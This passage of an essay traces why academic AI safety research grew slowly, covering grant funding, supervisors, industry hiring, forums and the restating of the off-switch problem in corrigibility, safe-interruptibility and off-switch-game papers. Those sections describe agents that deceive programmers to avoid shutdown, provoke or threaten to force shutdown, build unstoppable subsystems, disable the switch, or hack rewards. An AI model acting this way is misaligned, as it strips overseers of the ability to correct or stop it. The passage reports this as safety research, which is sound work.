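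The terms of the grants also put people off. After feedback from reviewers, the organisers told finalists that proposals for less than $100,000, about the cost of one student for one year, were more likely to succeed. The grants capped university overheads at 15%, much less than American universities usually charge, and some applicants did not know whether they were supposed to negotiate this with their employers. Several told Open Philanthropy that they were thinking of dropping out. They stayed, but some strong proposals from leading institutions disappeared between rounds. Open Philanthropy thought the terms might have been part of the reason, and that the loss of these proposals might help explain why the winning projects included relatively little on deep learning, then the most active part of the field.

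These grants were also a poor way to support a doctorate. Many projects had budgets averaging about $60,000 a year, less than Open Philanthropy expected one student to cost. The institute had to issue its three-year awards as a series of one-year grants, which made it harder for professors to plan hiring. Farquhar warned that much of the academic money would run out in 2018, when a student who had started in 2016 would be less than halfway through. A professor might well spend such a grant on a summer salary, a workshop or part of an existing student's time, but be reluctant to promise a new student five years of safety research.

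So the call shows that unmet demand was certainly more than the $1.2 million Open Philanthropy added and much less than $93 million. A call for larger grants that each lasted as long as a doctorate would have been a better test, because it would have attracted the professors for whom $60,000 a year was not worth the trouble.

### How much of the work was relabelled

Two years after the call, Open Philanthropy had become more worried about proposals that were nominally about AI safety but continued work the researchers would have done anyway. Its concern is fairly credible because it was commenting on grants it had helped fund and had good reason to defend. It named no projects, to avoid harming anyone's reputation, and didn't estimate how common the practice was.

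Its rough sorting of the 37 projects gives some idea:

- Four seemed particularly likely to help the field grow.
- Nine others seemed promising and unlikely to have happened without the grants.
- Eight went to people or organisations in effective altruism that would probably have done something similar anyway.
- Six concerned policy and strategy, and at least some of these would probably have happened anyway.
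- Two went to a charity that teaches reasoning skills and to its summer programme for students.

If these groups don't overlap, they cover 29 projects and leave eight that Open Philanthropy did not describe. It considered only 13 of the 37, about a third, to be clearly both valuable and new, and it had little confidence in these judgements because it had not studied the projects closely.

The other 24 were not all relabelled. For instance, MIRI won a grant for research on aligning superintelligent systems with human interests, which it was already doing. The grant may not have caused much new work, but MIRI was clearly not pretending to care about the problem. Relabelling in the strict sense was a risk mainly among the university computer scientists, and it is hard to identify even there. One project, at Oregon State University, was about detecting and explaining anomalies. GiveWell's *Future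 of Life Institute grant* (2015), an early version of the foundation's account, gave it as an example of making systems cope with unfamiliar situations. A researcher could run the same experiments out of fear of extinction or to improve a fraud detector.

By April 2017 the grantees had published 43 peer-reviewed papers and had organised or taken part in 87 workshops. It is less clear whether the grants changed what people worked on in the long run. If twenty academic groups had moved into existential safety for good, there would probably have been more than the nine safety papers counted at the three main conferences in 2019. The count left out much work on reliability, and some grantees will have published in journals or at other conferences, but most of the groups had probably gone back to their usual topics or had never left them.

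A few grantees did change the field. Russell led one of the three projects on learning human preferences and opened his Berkeley centre a year later. Jacob Steinhardt, then a doctoral student, used some of the money for a workshop at ICML in 2016, which Open Philanthropy thought had been good for the field. He later became a professor at Berkeley with students of his own. Research topics continue in universities when students become professors and train new students, and this process took until about the end of the decade to produce one professor.

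### How many professors could supervise

Nobody seems to have counted the faculty members who would have supervised existential-risk-motivated work by 2020. As a rough guess, if one in five of the 37 university researchers estimated earlier was a professor, there were about seven. Tripling that to allow for hidden sympathisers gives about 22. With so few worldwide, a student who picked a university without checking first would almost certainly have found no willing supervisor there.

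More professors approved of the work than were prepared to supervise it. Leech listed ten influential researchers who supported the subject, including Russell, Bengio and Judea Pearl, but noted that their support was often "only verbal approval". Some of the ten worked at companies and had no doctoral students. He thought the safety community had too few people who could guide and train juniors, while universities had a much better supply of senior researchers.

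A commenter on *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* replied that these senior researchers wouldn't necessarily have anything useful to teach about safety. The commenter's impression was that most people who did safety research at universities had advisors without very smart thoughts about long-term alignment. This harsh judgement rests on one person's acquaintances, but it also shows that a few students managed without an expert, presumably because a tolerant advisor let them work on what they wanted. A student can learn to run experiments and write papers from almost any good computer scientist. Choosing the right problem is harder to learn that way, and it matters most when few people in the field agree on what the problems are.

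Leech found junior academics much more favourable to alignment than senior ones, and much more likely to want to work on it. This matches Krueger's stories of students whose professors told them that it was a waste of time. In computer science the professor usually holds the grant, so this disagreement mattered more than it would have in a subject like philosophy, where students often choose their topics freely.

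### The pull of industry

DeepMind and OpenAI hired some people who might have become professors. Farquhar reported that several key researchers had moved to the two companies from non-profit and academic organisations, including MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute. He assumed that a company spent about $300,000 a year on each researcher, including computing and other costs. Many of the 2015 projects had to support a whole team on a fifth of that. Paul Christiano, who had led one of the 2015 projects on learning human preferences, joined OpenAI rather than a university department.

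Industry laboratories had few safety researchers at first. Farquhar estimated that, at the end of 2016, DeepMind had the equivalent of three or four full-time researchers working on safety, most of whom had just arrived, and that OpenAI and Google's own AI laboratory each had the equivalent of 0.5 to 1.5. His forecast of $2.1 million for industry in 2017 corresponds to about seven people, the same as the lower guess for the number of supervising professors in the world.

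When a field loses a likely professor, it also loses the students that person would have supervised. A professor with five students adds six people to the field at any time, and the students may later supervise others. But these losses take years to appear. Someone who joined DeepMind in 2016 instead of becoming an assistant professor would have taken on a first student in about 2017, who would have graduated in about 2022. By 2020 the seven missing professors might have had a couple of dozen students between them, which is a lot compared with 37, but only if all seven had found faculty jobs and enough grants. Some were philosophers or had already left academia, so the loss was probably much smaller.

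The companies also made the subject safer to study. A doctoral student who wrote about alignment in 2018 could hope for a well-paid job at a laboratory, even if no university department wanted alignment researchers. This must have encouraged some students to take the risk, but it would also have led many of them to leave universities as soon as they graduated.

### Were good applicants scarcer than money?

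Funders have often said that they could find more money than good people to give it to, and the 2015 call for proposals gives this some support. The Future of Life Institute polled its reviewers and gave Open Philanthropy an estimate of how many high-quality proposals it had received. Open Philanthropy read the proposals and thought them strong overall, but found significantly fewer very strong ones than the estimate had implied. An extra $1.2 million was enough to fund all the best proposals, so the foundation had no obvious reason to offer $20 million.

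But a shortage of good applicants can itself result from earlier shortages of money. People learn to write strong proposals on a subject by working on it, usually as students on somebody else's grant. A commenter on *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* made a similar point about recent years, arguing that if few people are good enough to be useful, funders should spend more on finding and training them. This applies even more strongly to 2015, when no university programme had ever trained anyone for this work.

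Funders may also have recognised good applicants most easily among people they already knew. GiveWell disclosed that five applicants had been employees or associates of the Future of Humanity Institute, where one of its analysts was also an associate, and that MIRI's director shared a house with two others. Open Philanthropy thought the panel had been fair to both mainstream academics and the safety community, and there is no particular evidence that it wasn't. But a computer scientist outside these circles had fewer chances to learn what the funders wanted, and some applicants complained that they couldn't tell which research was eligible.

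Another objection is that government agencies fund topics their referees think are important. Most researchers in the 2016 survey ranked work on Russell's problem below other work in AI, so a panel of them would have turned down most proposals about it. On this view, researchers' doubts caused the lack of money, so listing both would count the same cause twice.

This is largely true of governments, but private donors were mostly an exception. Musk and the donors behind Open Philanthropy did not need the average computer scientist to agree with them, and they provided almost all the academic funding in Farquhar's table. Their money reached professors whose colleagues were still unconvinced, but it could not make those colleagues willing to supervise safety research. A student whose advisor thought the subject silly would have had trouble even with a fellowship.

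The 2015 call gives very rough limits on the effect of money in the hurdle model. If the institute had funded all 300 applicants, and the losers had been as likely as the winners to do existential-risk-motivated work, the call would have produced about eight times as much of it. This estimate is too high, because the reviewers picked the proposals that best fitted the call. If they had already funded everyone worth funding, more money would have added almost nothing in the short run. Equally hard hurdles would imply a factor of 2.4, which lies between these limits but also includes the effects of advisors and workable problems. With the same few professors, more money alone would probably have less than doubled the field by 2020.

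Earlier funding could have done more. Professors ready to supervise in 2015 had typically started their doctorates between about 2000 and 2008. MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute were then almost the only organisations working on the subject, and neither could award a doctorate in computer science. A donor who had paid for ten students in 2005 might have produced two or three professors by 2015, in time to supervise the students who had read *Superintelligence*. But almost no computer scientist would have agreed to supervise those ten in 2005, and it is unclear what they would have worked on.

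## Problems that were hard to state precisely

A doctoral student needs a question that examiners can tell has been answered. In 2005, people worried about advanced AI had almost no such questions to offer. A student could have written an essay on why a superintelligent machine would be dangerous, but computer science departments rarely award doctorates for essays, and the essay would not have helped the next student decide what to try.

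### Three things a problem can lack

People often call early AI safety research vague, by which they may mean any of three things. Sometimes researchers had no agreed formulation of the problem, so two competent people could read the same result and disagree about whether it was progress. Sometimes they had a clear question but no system to test it on. Sometimes they had both but no benchmark, so they couldn't rank methods.

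A problem can be well-posed without a benchmark. Fermat's Last Theorem takes one line to state, and although it took more than 350 years to prove, mathematicians could tell that a proof for one more exponent was progress. A benchmark can also make up for the lack of a precise definition. Nobody has precisely defined what it is to see a dog, but ImageNet's scores were enough for image recognition to advance quickly.

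Researchers have to work out a missing formulation by thinking, but if the system they want to study doesn't exist yet, they may have to wait for it or use a toy model in its place. A small team can build a benchmark in a few months, but only after somebody has decided what the score should measure. So if the field mainly lacked formulations before 2015, benchmarks built then would probably have measured the wrong things.

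The problem of a machine that resists being switched off is a good test case because researchers restated it several times within a few years.

### The informal worry

Alan Turing suggested in a 1951 radio talk that people might keep thinking machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) quotes the talk. In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro gave an early version of the instrumental convergence argument that Russell and LeCun later debated.

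The argument could go on indefinitely because neither side had said what the machine knew, what it could do about the switch, or what would count as resisting.

### A utility function with a button

In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) turned the worry into a mathematical problem. They called an AI system corrigible if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it, and they studied shutdown as the simplest kind of correction. In their model, the agent acts, the programmers either press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. The agent always chooses the action that maximises its expected utility, where utility is a number for how good an outcome is by the agent's own standards.

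The programmers start with two utility functions. One describes the agent's normal job and may contain mistakes, and the other rewards shutting down. The task is to combine them so that the agent meets five conditions:

- It shuts down when somebody presses the button.
- It has no incentive to prevent the press.
- It has no incentive to cause the press.
- Any new agents or subsystems it builds also obey the button.
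- Otherwise it does its normal job.

The obvious way to combine the two utility functions is to use the normal one if nobody presses the button and the shutdown one if somebody does. Soares and colleagues proved that this fails when the reward for shutting down is too low or too high. For illustration, suppose the normal job is worth 10 and the programmers have a 50% chance of pressing the button. The agent can lower that chance to 10% by deceiving them or raise it to 90% by misbehaving, and either action reduces its utility by 1. The table gives the expected utility of each choice.

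| Reward for shutting down | Work honestly | Deceive the programmers | Provoke a shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 8.3 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | 18.9 |

Honest work is the agent's best option only in the middle row, where shutting down is worth as much as carrying on. But the value of carrying on changes. If the agent won a lottery and could suddenly do its job much better, a reward of 10 for shutting down would be too low, and deception would again be its best option.

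Soares and colleagues therefore examined a method that Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute, one of the paper's authors, had proposed. It adds a correction to the shutdown reward, which depends on the agent's first action:

correction = (expected normal utility if nobody presses) − (expected shutdown utility if somebody presses)

With this correction, the agent expects the same utility whether or not someone presses the button, so it has no incentive to change the chance of a press. It also shuts down when told to. But the method fails in two other ways.

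One failure is that the agent can build machines that ignore the shutdown button. Suppose it is writing software for heavy construction machinery, and making the machinery obey the button would reduce normal utility by 0.01. If the machinery kept running after a shutdown, the loss under the shutdown function would be 1,000. The agent still doesn't make the machinery obey, because the correction rises by 1,000 to keep the two cases equal. The result is the same however small the reduction and however large the loss.

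In the other failure, the agent gains by arranging for its shutdown button to be pressed after bad luck. Suppose a coin toss gives the agent 10 if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. Watching the coin is worth 5. But the agent could also build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then goes unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the expected normal utility without a press is 10. The correction credits the agent with the same 10 when the arm presses the button. Building the arm is therefore worth 10, although it doesn't affect the coin. In a more serious setting, an agent that could not reach its own button might threaten or cause damage after any disappointing result to get people to press it.

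Soares and colleagues thought a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might fix the coin problem, but they found the machinery problem harder. They also noticed that two of their conditions conflict. An agent that does its normal job as well as possible will not spend effort on making its subsystems obedient, and nobody had specified how much effort it should spend.

"Corrigibility" stated the shutdown problem precisely enough to prove that particular proposals failed, but it did not say exactly what success would be. It also assumed that programmers could already write down a utility function for safe shutdown, which Soares and colleagues called unrealistic. For example, an agent halfway through putting up a building might endanger people by stopping at once, or spend days taking the building down. Soares and colleagues also thought it quite likely that researchers would eventually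 use a framework that looked nothing like theirs. Their candor might well have discouraged a student choosing a thesis topic.

The framework has lasted longer than expected. Nayebi (2026) restated its five conditions as a starting point in a paper for a machine ethics workshop.

### Interruptions during learning

A reinforcement learning program tries actions, receives rewards and gradually shifts towards the actions that bring more reward. Like many AI systems, it doesn't begin with a utility function and a list of probabilities. In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong asked what happens to such a program if people keep interrupting it.

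"Safely Interruptible Agents" describes a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and then a person has to shut the robot down and carry it in, so it gets no reward. If we ignore the time spent walking, an outdoor job is worth 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors, which nobody intended to teach it. A robot that learns from interruptions in this way might also learn to avoid the person who can shut it down.

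Orseau and Armstrong first treated an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's behaviour, not as an event in its surroundings. During the interruption, the robot follows a separate set of instructions, such as "stop moving". They then called a learning method safely interruptible if, in the long run, it ends up with the behaviour that would be best if it were never interrupted again.

Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning, a standard method, is already safely interruptible under standard conditions, but that Sarsa, a close relative, isn't. Q-learning estimates an action's value using the value of the best action available next, while Sarsa uses the value of the action the robot actually takes next. Suppose the best next action is worth 10, but an interruption forces the robot to stand still, which is worth 0. Q-learning uses the 10 and Sarsa uses the 0, so interruptions affect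 what Sarsa learns. Orseau and Armstrong also showed that Sarsa can be made safely interruptible by having it use an action drawn from its uninterrupted behaviour.

This version was much closer to ordinary computer science than the 2015 one. It had a definition, proofs about standard textbook algorithms, and systems that anyone could run. MIRI (2016) welcomed it as a new approach to corrigibility, and newspapers called it Google's "big red button."

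Orseau and Armstrong's definition also left out much of the original worry. They assumed that the designers had given the robot a correct reward function, whereas Soares and colleagues wanted a shutdown button because the designers might have got the goal wrong. Orseau and Armstrong's proofs for Q-learning and the repaired Sarsa also require that the robot can get from any situation to any other, so nothing it does is irreversible. The guarantee holds only in the limit, so a robot could satisfy the definition and still behave badly for a long time before the effects of interruptions faded.

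### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a Berkeley group that included Russell, dropped the assumption that the robot knows its goal. In their game, the robot's purpose is to do what is best for a human, but it is unsure what that is. It has an action in mind, which is worth some amount U to the human, and U may be negative. The robot has three choices:

- Act at once, bypassing the human, which yields U.
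- Switch itself off, which yields 0.
- Propose the action and wait. The human then allows it, which yields U, or switches the robot off, which yields 0.

Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that U is 10 and a 40% chance that it is −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average. Waiting for the human to decide is worth 6 if the human always allows a good action and stops a bad one. The robot therefore gains 4 by leaving the switch alone, even though it thinks its plan is probably good.

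Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved in general that if the human decides correctly, waiting for that decision is never worse than the robot's other choices, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. This is because the human's decision works like information the robot gets without giving anything up, which can't leave it worse off if it uses the information properly.

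The result changes if the human makes mistakes. In the table, U has the same values, and the human makes the wrong choice 10% of the time, whether the action is good or bad.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Act at once | Wait, human never errs | Wait, human errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 8.5 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9 |

In this example, the robot does best to wait only if it is more likely than the human to be wrong. A robot that is 95% sure it is right should ignore a human who errs 10% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and probably shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

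When the robot's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², they showed that the benefit of waiting is

Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C)

Here E[π′] measures how strongly the human's decision responds to the true value of the action, and Pr(C) is the chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess. More uncertainty raises Δ, while a more one-sided expectation or a more erratic human tends to lower it. A designer can't make the robot as uncertain as possible, because it would then be useless. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes this as a fine balance and recasts the game so that Nature first picks the value of the action.

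The game also leaves out a lot. It is played once, the human's decision is the robot's only source of information, and the robot already aims at the human's good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that if the robot had another way to learn about U, it might disable the switch, gather that information, and then decide for itself.

MIRI had already objected to this general approach. In 2015, Soares and colleagues imagined a system that maximises people's inner satisfaction but is unsure what satisfies them. It would investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better, but would resist anybody who tried to stop it drugging people, because it has no uncertainty about whether satisfaction is the right thing to maximise. The off-switch theorem doesn't resolve this objection, because it assumes that the robot interprets the human's behaviour correctly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left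 misinterpretation for future work.

Even so, the two groups could now say exactly where they differed, which was clear progress from arguing about whether machines want to survive. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that if the robot treats the human's choice as random, waiting is never better than the best of its other two choices. They compared this to the indifference in the 2015 paper. The incentive to wait comes from assuming that the human's decision carries information.

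| Version | What it made precise | What it assumed away |
|---|---|---|
| Soares and colleagues, 2015 | Conditions for obeying a button, and why simple rewards fail | Learning, and how to define safe shutdown |
| Orseau and Armstrong, 2016 | Which learning methods interruptions distort | Mistakes in the reward function |
| Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2016 | When uncertainty makes waiting worthwhile | Misreading the human, and other sources of information |

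None of the three papers needed a benchmark. A scored test of interruptibility came with DeepMind's AI Safety Gridworlds in 2017.

### Five problems in machine learning terms

Formal work on off-switches suited people who liked proofs, but most machine learning researchers train systems and measure what happens. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) was written for them. It defined an accident as harmful, unexpected behaviour that a system's designer did not intend, and sorted accidents by where the design went wrong. It used an office-cleaning robot to illustrate all five of its research problems.

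| Problem | What the robot might do | Where the fault lies |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because that is faster | The objective is wrong |
| Reward hacking | Disable its vision so that it sees no mess | The objective is wrong |
| Scalable oversight | Throw away a lost phone because it can't ask about every object | The right objective is too costly to check often |
| Safe exploration | Try a wet mop on an electrical outlet | The learning process is unsafe |
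| Distributional shift | Use office habits on a factory floor | Training didn't cover the situation |

The discussion of side effects shows how the restatement worked. It isn't practical to list everything a robot shouldn't break, so one might penalise the robot for any change to its surroundings. But then it would also try to stop other people from changing things. One could instead penalise only differences from what would have happened if the robot had done nothing. That fails if the robot is carrying a heavy box, because doing nothing would mean dropping it. Another idea was to limit the robot's influence, using a standard measure of how many different futures its actions can bring about. But by that measure, a button that cuts power to a million homes gives the robot very little influence, because the robot can only press it or not press it.

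A student could take any of these failures and use existing software to look for a better penalty. The paper also proposed experiments. One was to train a speech recogniser on a standard dataset and make it report its own uncertainty accurately on noisy or accented speech, without getting worse on the original data. This is nearly a benchmark, since it specifies the data and what would count as success.

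"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" mentions the switch-off problem only briefly, in its section on side effects, as a related issue that is interesting in its own right. It also discusses superintelligence only briefly. Amodei and colleagues thought accidents could be discussed productively without extreme scenarios, because invoking them can lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision". They described MIRI's work as more philosophical than their own and noted that it had not focused much on modern machine learning.

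Some of the five problems were better defined than others. Safe exploration and distributional shift already had a sizeable literature, while the paper described its ideas on side effects and reward hacking as preliminary. The clearest problems were therefore mostly ones that academics were already working on for reasons unrelated to extinction. Much of the later growth was in such areas.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) calls the list a commonly cited taxonomy, matches three of its problems to real cases, and examines difficulties that existing frameworks don't adequately cover. A definition that makes a problem easy to study can leave out some of what makes it hard in practice, as the switch-off papers also found.

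If the main obstacle had been stating the problems precisely, we would expect a surge of papers after 2016. The nine safety papers counted at the main conferences in 2019 show no such surge, though three years is a short time for a new topic.

### What reviewers made of MIRI's agenda

Open Philanthropy was interested in funding work related to *Concrete Problems*. In the same year, it had to decide how much to give MIRI, whose agent foundations research was very different from what most machine learning researchers did. Open Philanthropy found this research unusually hard to evaluate, so it set up an extensive review.

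MIRI submitted five results from the previous eighteen months. Four were about logical uncertainty, the problem of assigning reasonable probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too long to check. For example, before anyone calculates the trillionth digit of pi, it seems reasonable to give a 10% chance that it is a 7, even though the digit is already determined. Ordinary probability theory doesn't explain how to do this, because it treats mathematical facts as certain. The fifth was about how a program can reason reliably about programs similar to itself.

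Two of Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers read each of the four written papers. The foundation also hired seven computer science professors and one graduate student as outside reviewers. Daniel Dewey, its programme officer for AI risk, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda and how it might make advanced AI safer. Everyone except the outside reviewers then met for a day.

The reviewers mostly found MIRI's work technically non-trivial but unimpressive. The exception was a paper on a program that checks proofs about itself, which its reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have written. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what a bright graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. It gave MIRI $500,000 instead of the $1.5 million a year for two years it had considered.

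Open Philanthropy's doubts about the relevance of MIRI's research bear more directly on whether the problems were well-posed. Its advisers generally didn't think that solving them would be crucial for reducing the risk. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the use of large neural networks, led to transformative AI within twenty years. Open Philanthropy held this view tentatively, and some advisers thought versions of the research could be very valuable. It had asked the outside academics to help judge only how much progress MIRI had made. They could assess a theorem about logical uncertainty, but Open Philanthropy had trouble finding anybody clearly qualified to judge whether that theorem would make an AI system safer.

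The four Open Philanthropy advisers, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, were not entirely neutral. They had co-written *Concrete Problems*, as MIRI (2016) mentioned when it announced the grant, and so had just publicly backed a different approach from MIRI's. Christiano, who had thought about these questions the longest, was the most optimistic about MIRI's work. This may mean that the work looks better to people who understand it, or that people tend to like a subject they have spent years on.

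Before the review, MIRI predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed unless they had much more time for discussion, whether or not it had made progress. The prediction came true, but this doesn't help either side much. A research programme may be right even if competent outsiders can't tell its successes from its failures, but it lacks the agreement that makes a problem well-posed.

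Dewey published his own assessment in 2017. MIRI answered this sort of criticism by arguing that researchers should start with the problems they understand least. The argument has some force, because thousands of engineers can work on a problem once somebody has stated it clearly, but nobody can hurry the earlier work of figuring out what to ask. *Corrigibility* makes a similar case for understanding correction before anybody builds a system able to resist it. Starting with the easy problems is a mistake if such understanding takes thirty years.

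People working on poorly understood problems get little warning when they go wrong. A group could spend ten years on logical uncertainty and then discover that the AI systems people actually build don't need it. MIRI may have partly accepted this, since in May 2016 it announced a second agenda based on machine learning. In 2017 Open Philanthropy renewed its support for MIRI with $3.75 million over three years.

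MIRI's approach of starting with the least understood problems suited university departments very poorly. A student who did this might have nothing to show after five years, and the examiners might not be able to tell whether that was the student's fault.

### Whether a precise statement was enough

Several cases suggest that a precise problem statement was enough to get a paper accepted, even without a benchmark, as it should have been if researchers mainly lacked precise problems. *Safely Interruptible Agents* appeared in 2016 at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, a respected peer-reviewed conference. Other researchers extended its definition to groups of agents that learn together, and NeurIPS published the result. In 2016, NeurIPS also published the Berkeley group's theory of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, on which the off-switch game builds. In that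 theory, a robot and a human both work towards the human's goals, but only the human knows what they are. Even MIRI's paper on self-checking programs had appeared in 2015 at a conference on interactive theorem proving (building proofs with the help of software).

Reviewers accepted some work that lacked a score and some that was connected with runaway machines. Orseau and Armstrong, for example, wrote openly that some people feared a superintelligent agent might resist shutdown, and they offered one of their proofs as a counterexample.

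These papers were accepted, but nobody has a list of similar papers that reviewers rejected. The accepted papers also had advantages, since Russell and his Berkeley colleague Pieter Abbeel were well known and Orseau worked at DeepMind. A student with the same theorem and no famous co-author might have had more trouble publishing it.

Theorems also give fewer researchers something to work on than benchmarks do. Once someone has proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible, the next student has to find a new question. Hundreds of students can work on the same benchmark, each trying a slightly different method and reporting whether it raised the score. A precise formulation could therefore let a few able theorists publish at good conferences without creating a field that an average doctoral student could join.

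### Were academics right to wait?

One could argue that theorists who started in 2005 were guessing, and that academics were sensible to wait and lost little by doing so. Before deep learning, nobody knew what an advanced AI system would look like, and a formal problem about the wrong kind of system may be worthless. All three switch-off papers assume an agent that maximises utility or reward. Burden et al. point out that people don't obviously behave like that, so human-level intelligence doesn't require it. They also observe that the deep learning revolution gave researchers a better idea of what advanced AI might be, and that experimental work on safety grew as a result.

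The opposing view is that academics are supposed to turn vague worries into precise questions. Turing gave a precise account of computation in 1936, before electronic computers existed. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) mentions a proposal, made more than twenty years earlier, that AI researchers look for ways to formalise Isaac Asimov's rule that robots must not harm humans. That proposal dealt mainly with the planning programs of its day, but it shows that researchers could already conceive of the task.

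*The role of academia in AI Safety*, a forum post, argued that better definitions of the subproblems would let senior academics try to solve them and would make progress measurable. In the long argument that followed about who should do this work, one commenter answered that the field couldn't get accepted problems and methods just by wishing for them, because nobody had chosen to be without them. Another suggested that the safety community supply problem statements and benchmarks for academics to solve. A third replied that anyone who can simplify a problem that well may already have done the hardest part.

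The same discussion included an example suggesting that a clear problem was not always enough to attract academics. One commenter thought that an approach to interpretability that tries to work out the mechanisms inside a neural network had been well-defined for at least two years, yet most of the progress had come from companies. Another pointed out that widely used tools for explaining a model's outputs had come from universities. Both can be right, because studying mechanisms needed large models and staff time that universities often lacked, while work on the explanation tools could use almost any model.

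The switch-off problem is evidence against the argument that researchers had to wait for more advanced AI before they could state safety problems precisely. The off-switch game uses expected values and a small table of payoffs, which economists had by the 1950s. It requires no neural network, large computer or knowledge of what advanced AI will look like. Turing had already mentioned turning off the power, but the game came 65 years later because hardly anybody with the right training thought the question was worth even a little time.

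Some of these problems may have stayed vague because researchers doubted the worries behind them. People have to care about a worry before they will do the tedious work of making it precise, and most of the people who cared before 2015 were not academic computer scientists. Doubt doesn't explain every case, since nobody could have studied how a large language model misleads its users before such models existed.

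How much the lack of precise problems explains depends on the year. In 2010, a sympathetic professor who asked for a well-posed problem would have received an essay, and perhaps an argument, instead. By 2017, the same professor could have chosen among several formal papers that ended with open questions, or a list of experiments to run on existing software. Some of the researchers Gates later interviewed still said they would need a specific question before working on alignment, so either they hadn't seen the available questions or the questions didn't fit their skills.

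## A community with its own forums

Some of the questions that Gates's interviewees wanted were already on websites that few academics read. Yudkowsky started LessWrong, a community blog about reasoning, in 2009, and people worried about AI discussed the danger there for years. By 2018 they had a second site for technical work. Both sites were free, but academics had little professional reason to read them, and writing only for them was unlikely to lead to a professorship.

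### What a forum post does for a career

Hiring committees in computer science mainly look at peer-reviewed papers and how often others cite them. A student who spends six months on a careful LessWrong post has nothing to show a committee, and someone else may get the credit by later turning the idea into a paper. A commenter on Krueger's *Publish or perish* (2023) warned of this and added that people who stay on the forum get fewer citations and less recognition.

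The posts could also be hard for outsiders to follow. MIRI's *November 2018 Newsletter* (2018) lists one called "When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well". EDT and CDT are evidential and causal decision theory, two rival accounts of rational choice that a philosopher would recognise. ADT is asymptotic decision theory, a newer idea from within the community. Most machine learning researchers would probably have recognised none of the three.

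The same newsletter lists "Addressing Three Problems with Counterfactual Corrigibility", a post on making AI systems accept correction. Orseau and Armstrong's conference paper on a similar question had led to a NeurIPS paper by other researchers. This one comparison doesn't prove much, since the conference paper's result was about standard algorithms and so was also easier to build on. But few people who weren't already following the subject would have come across the post.

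Forum writers also missed things that outsiders knew. Another commenter on *Publish or perish*, who wrote for both journals and forums, thought people could easily mistake their work for progress when a reviewer would quickly have dismissed it as a duplicate. Transformer reports that NLP researchers have a similar complaint about newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal parts produce its behaviour. They say these newcomers keep rediscovering existing methods because they don't engage with mainstream conferences. That complaint is recent, but there is no obvious reason forum writers would have been better informed in 2018.

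### Who could post on the Alignment Forum

The technical site began around 2015 as the Agent Foundations Forum, according to the online reference entry *AI Alignment Forum*. At first its administrators invited the members, and everyone else could only read. The Alignment Forum replaced it on 29 October 2018. Habryka (2018) wrote in *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum* that a core goal was to make it easier for new people to start technical alignment research, partly through better introductory material.

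The forum launched with 50 to 100 members, mostly people at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind and the Oxford and Berkeley centres, and their collaborators. Only members could post or comment directly, and the developers expected to add new members rarely. Everyone else could write on LessWrong, where all the forum's posts also appeared, and members could promote good contributions from there to the forum.

A newcomer could become a member by writing comments that existing members promoted, by attending certain events, or by being known to a moderator for good alignment work. In one round, a moderator went through a backlog of applications and approved three or four people. Transformer points out that working on alignment for a living was not enough by itself. The moderators came to think of members as curators more than authors, which helps explain the high bar, but a professor who had just become interested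 could easily have thought the forum was closed to outsiders.

This system was more open than a university in that nobody needed a degree, so it suited an unknown nineteen-year-old with a good idea. But the usual way in was to post on LessWrong, next to essays on transhumanism, which made it a poor fit for an established computer scientist. Krueger, who used the site himself, wrote that some of the claims on it led established academics to place its users at the peak of "mount stupid", where people are most confident and know least.

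Workshops brought the two groups together more easily. They run alongside the large conferences, and their reviewers are usually more willing to accept early or unusual work than those for the main programme. MIRI presented *Corrigibility* at an AAAI workshop in 2015, and Steinhardt's workshop at ICML followed in 2016. MIRI also ran its own AI Risk for Computer Scientists workshops, where technical people could discuss the arguments in person. But a workshop paper counts for much less than a main conference paper, so these events could introduce students to the subject but not give them a way to make a career of it.

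### MIRI stops publishing most of its research

On 22 November 2018, less than a month after the Alignment Forum opened, Nate Soares announced that MIRI would keep most of its new results internal. Under this policy, which MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) calls "nondisclosed-by-default", staff would release a result only after explicitly deciding to, usually because they expected its release to help with safety.

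It was a striking step in a field where researchers routinely put their papers online before peer review. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) called it the most extreme reaction yet to worries about publishing dangerous work. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, thought the experiment was useful, if only because others could learn from what happened. OpenAI had already said in its charter that it expected to publish less in future for safety and security reasons.

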